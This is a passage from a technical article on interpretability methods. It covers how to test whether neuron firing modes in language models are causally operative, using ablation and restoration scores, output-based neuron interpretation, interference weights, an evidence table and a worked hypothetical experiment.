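In the range of strong activity, the simulated firings recovered 73% of the damage that the test could have restored. If $L$ is the model's loss, the score has the form

$$\frac{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{simulated}}}{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{ceiling}}},$$

where $L_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the loss after the greatest possible restoration. The choice of denominator matters. Suppose ablation raises the loss by 0.100, and the best possible simulation would remove 0.080 of this. Recovering 73% of 0.080 removes 0.058, which is only 58% of the total damage.

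This is much better evidence than a plausible label. A description that predicted firings in the wrong places would send the wrong signals to later layers and probably recover little. The descriptions also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which may be easy to rule out. For the Colorado neuron, passages about Utah or Wyoming would be a harder test. The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

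The restoration test mainly validates a description's account of when the neuron fires and how strongly. Once the experimenters insert the simulated activity, the neuron's own output weights and the rest of the network determine the effect. Two descriptions that correctly list the same firing contexts would therefore lead to the same simulated activity and the same score, even if one gives the neuron's true function and the other wrongly claims that it detects grammar errors.

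The test can also miss a rare mode. If the common mode causes 95% of the damage, a description that omits the rare mode could still recover up to 95%. To test both modes, the experimenters would have to block and restore each one separately.

A May 2026 article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread shows that features with similar descriptions can have different causal roles. The researchers collected ten groups of three to five learned features with similar-looking descriptions. In each group, only one feature had a steering effect on a particular prompt when they multiplied its activity by a negative number. For a prompt asking the colour of a sapphire, three features seemed to be about blue, but closer inspection showed that at least one was not specific to blue.

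### Judging a neuron by what it writes

Researchers can also start from a neuron's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpreted neurons' output vectors with the J-lens, which uses average gradients to estimate which words a signal in the middle of the model represents. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off and by moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

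One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John. Classifying the neuron by its inputs would give it two unrelated modes, even though its output has the same role in both prompts. Its gate opens only when its activity is negative, so it promotes the name by adding $-\mathbf{w}$ to the residual stream. A list of texts with high positive activity would therefore misrepresent what the neuron does.

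In about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time. This removes one reason to think neurons are uninterpretable, but it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have only one mode, because a neuron could contribute one concept in one context and a different concept in another without contributing both at once.

They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. If so, modes may differ more in what triggers a neuron and in whether its contribution matters in that context than in what its output means for later layers.

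These conclusions depend partly on the J-lens, which can be noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey explain in *Circuits Updates* (2026) that the lens averages gradients from many token positions equally, and some of them corrupt the average. They improved the method by grouping similar activity and discarding the groups that gave poor readings. Switching off the "John" neuron and measuring the probability of "John" would test the neuron's role without the lens.

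Single neurons often fail a necessity test that checks only whether the model's answer is right or wrong. Shone and Dunlap found that experimenters usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. An experimenter can instead measure the change in the correct answer's logit, as in the experiments on GPT-2, or block the same mode in a group of neurons.

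In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered models with neurons' output vectors and found that this worked about as well as trained methods. Successful steering does not show that the model normally uses the vectors this way. The study also compared models before and after further training and found that the later behaviour reused neuron functions from pretraining. This reuse is better evidence that a function is a stable part of the network, because the function persists in behaviour that the original model did not have.

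### Strong connections with no useful role

An account of a mode usually includes the neurons it influences. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, show that picking out these neurons by their strongest connections can give the wrong answer. They trained a single-layer transformer and calculated its virtual weights. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one unit on another through the residual stream, calculated by multiplying the matrices along the route between them.

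The units in this analysis were tokens, positions, output logits and 4,096 features that stood in for the MLP block. About 331 million virtual weights connected these units, but the model had only 2.9 million parameters, so training could not set every virtual weight independently. When training strengthened a useful connection, it also changed others that shared the same parameters. Those that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour are called interference weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) had already studied them in invented models.

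The clearest example concerns the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the token "E" follows "IN". On the direct route from "IN" to the output, the largest virtual weight favours "utions". That connection can only make the predictions worse, because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. A researcher who inferred the function of "IN" from its strongest connection would wrongly conclude that it helps the model complete words with "utions".

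To identify such cases, Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each virtual weight. Effectiveness is the size of its effect on the output probabilities. For a weight $w$ to the logit of token $j$, they estimate it as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

where $s$ is the activity of the source, $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training text. Suppose the source is active with $s=1$. A weight of 5 to a token with a probability of one in a million scores 0.0000125. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.08, which is 6,400 times higher. The effectiveness of the real connection from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousandth of that of the most effective connections from "IN".

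Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the experimenters remove the weight. In the second invented case, removing it raises the loss by 0.865 if the favoured token is correct and lowers it by 0.135 if the token is wrong. The connection therefore helps on average if its token is correct more than 13.5% of the time. The token "utions" is never correct, so the connection to it is harmful whenever it has any effect.

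Large connections can also mislead when other effects cancel them. One feature in the model fires strongly on new lines in computer code. Its largest positive inputs come directly from token positions, but position also affects the feature through attention. The two effects almost cancel, leaving a nearly constant input, so position has little influence on when the feature fires. The model recognises the code through attention, and strong negative connections from spaces and other blank tokens stop the feature from firing strongly on them.

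Large weights aren't always misleading. For example, a feature for Chinese text had its largest connections to tokens common in Chinese, and these connections helped. Across the model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01. But moderately effective weights could be helpful or harmful, so effectiveness could not identify all the interference.

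This was a very small model, and Turner and colleagues say that their measures do not scale well to the largest models. The result still implies that a researcher should include a connection in an account of a mode only if it affects the output in the contexts where the mode occurs. Tracing circuits on actual inputs, as Tigges and colleagues do, should exclude many connections that never matter, but it might not exclude one that regularly pushes the model towards a wrong answer. Such a connection is causally operative, but it would be a mistake to describe it as the neuron's useful function.

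### An evidence ladder

The claim that a mode is causally operative combines several smaller claims. The table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest to establish.

| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Predict where the mode occurs in new text, including text that is similar but should not trigger it | Predictions work only against random text |
| Necessity | Block firings only when the mode is active | Blocking matched random firings does as much damage |
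| Specificity | Measure the effect on other functions | Other functions suffer about as much |
| Correct content | Patch the activity that the mode supposedly carries and predict the new answer | The answer doesn't change, or changes in an unpredicted way |
| Reuse | Repeat the patch with new tasks, wording and formats | The effect depends on the original examples |
| Survival against rivals | Run a test on which competing accounts make different predictions | A rival predicts the results as well or better |

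The matched firings in the second test should come from the same neurons as the mode's firings and have similar strengths. Their number should also match within each task, not just in total. Suppose mode A fires 1,000 times on task A and 50 times on task B. A control that blocks 525 random firings on each task matches the total but blocks far too few on task A.

The fourth test needs care because a single neuron adds the same vector in every mode. An experimenter can patch the earlier signals that drive the mode, only the route from the neuron to particular later parts, or a group of neurons whose combined activity carries more information. As with interchange interventions, the evidence is strongest when the predicted answer is correct for neither the source input nor the base input.

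A mode doesn't have to pass every test in order. A mode with a backup may pass the patching test but fail the necessity test until the experimenter blocks the backup too. A mode can also be operative and harmful, in which case blocking it would improve performance.

The last test requires more than a comparison with randomised networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing findings against explicit alternative hypotheses. One alternative to a functional mode is that the neurons have a single role and the researcher has divided their firings by topic.

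New contexts also matter because a mode that accounts for nearly all of a neuron's effect on ordinary text may not be the one that matters in unfamiliar situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to the Goodfire work, points out that researchers originally hoped to anticipate unexpected behaviour in such situations.

### A worked hypothetical case

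In this invented experiment, a model answers questions with two options. In task A it must pick the larger of two numbers, and in task B the earlier of two dates. A researcher found a group of neurons active in both tasks and divided their firings into mode A, for comparing numbers, and mode B, for comparing dates. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Intervention | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
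| None | 90 | 90 |
| Block mode A | 55 | 88 |
| Block mode B | 87 | 60 |
| Block matched random firings | 86 | 86 |
| Block mode A, then restore it from its description | 80 | Not measured |

For task A, the three main results are:

- The effect beyond control is $86-55=31$ points.
- The specificity gap is the damage from blocking mode A minus the damage from blocking mode B, or $(90-55)-(90-87)=32$ points.
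- The restored share is $(80-55)/(90-55)=25/35$, or about 71%.

The first result supports the claim that the blocked firings are necessary for normal performance on task A. Guessing would give 50%, so blocking these firings removes 35 of the 40 points the model gains over chance. If the two conditions used separate questions, the 31-point effect would have a margin of error of about 4 points with 1,000 questions per task and about 12 points with 100. Even the larger margin is too small to explain the effect.

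The second result supports specificity, at least between these two tasks. Task B has a similar gap of 28 points, so the experiment shows a double dissociation. Performance on each task also drops more when its own mode is blocked than when the other is, which counts against Shallice's alternative of a single system damaged to different degrees. Blocking mode A might still ruin an untested third task, such as counting.

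The 71% restoration supports the description of when the neurons fire and how strongly. This figure is a share of all the lost accuracy, so it is not directly comparable with Goodfire's 73%. If even perfect simulation of the strong firings could raise accuracy only to 85%, the restored share of the possible improvement would be 25 of 30 percentage points, or 83%.

The restoration also needs a control, such as giving the simulator the same questions with a description of the wrong mode. If this raised accuracy to 74%, the correct description would account for only 6 of the 25 restored points. The other 19 might come from restoring a typical level of activity. A capable simulator could also solve the questions itself and put information about the answers into the simulated firings, especially if it controls many neurons.

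A larger problem is that a rival account could produce every number in the table. Suppose the neurons have only one role, comparing two quantities of any kind. The researcher's rule labels their firings as mode A when the text contains ordinary numbers and as mode B when it contains dates. Blocking "mode A" disables the comparison on number questions but not on date questions, so only task A suffers. A few mislabelled firings would explain the small losses on the other task. A correct description of when the neurons fire would restore performance in this case too. The labelling rule would produce the double dissociation, even though the neurons had only one mode.

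Patching could show what information the group of neurons carries. For example, the source question might be "Which is larger, 31 or 74?" and the base question "Which is larger, 90 or 12?" If the group's activity indicates that the second option is the answer, copying that activity from the source to the base should make the model answer 12, which is correct for neither question. If the activity represents the larger number itself, the answer might change to 74. If the answer stays at 90, the hypothesis about what the neurons carry is probably wrong, or another pathway also carries that information.

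The researcher could then copy the same activity into "Which is earlier, 1492 or 1789?" If the neurons do one kind of comparison for both tasks, the model should often choose 1789, the second option. If the two modes carry different information, this swap should work much less well than swaps within a task. A failed swap would be weaker evidence for two modes than a successful one would be for a shared role, because even if the function is shared, the activity might also contain information about the task, as it did in the filter heads that selected items from lists.

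The researcher also hasn't tested whether mode A is reused in other questions. They could ask which of two buildings is taller, write the numbers as words, or put the question in another language. If mode A compares numbers, it should occur in these questions and carry the same information. If it occurs only in questions with the original wording, it may be a response to that template.

Finally, the researcher could divide the same firings by topic instead of by circuit and repeat all the interventions. If this also gave a specificity gap of about 32 points, the gap would not be evidence that the circuit-based modes were the right ones. The circuit-based account would gain support if its number-comparing mode also included firings in texts about dates, and blocking those firings impaired only the number comparisons.
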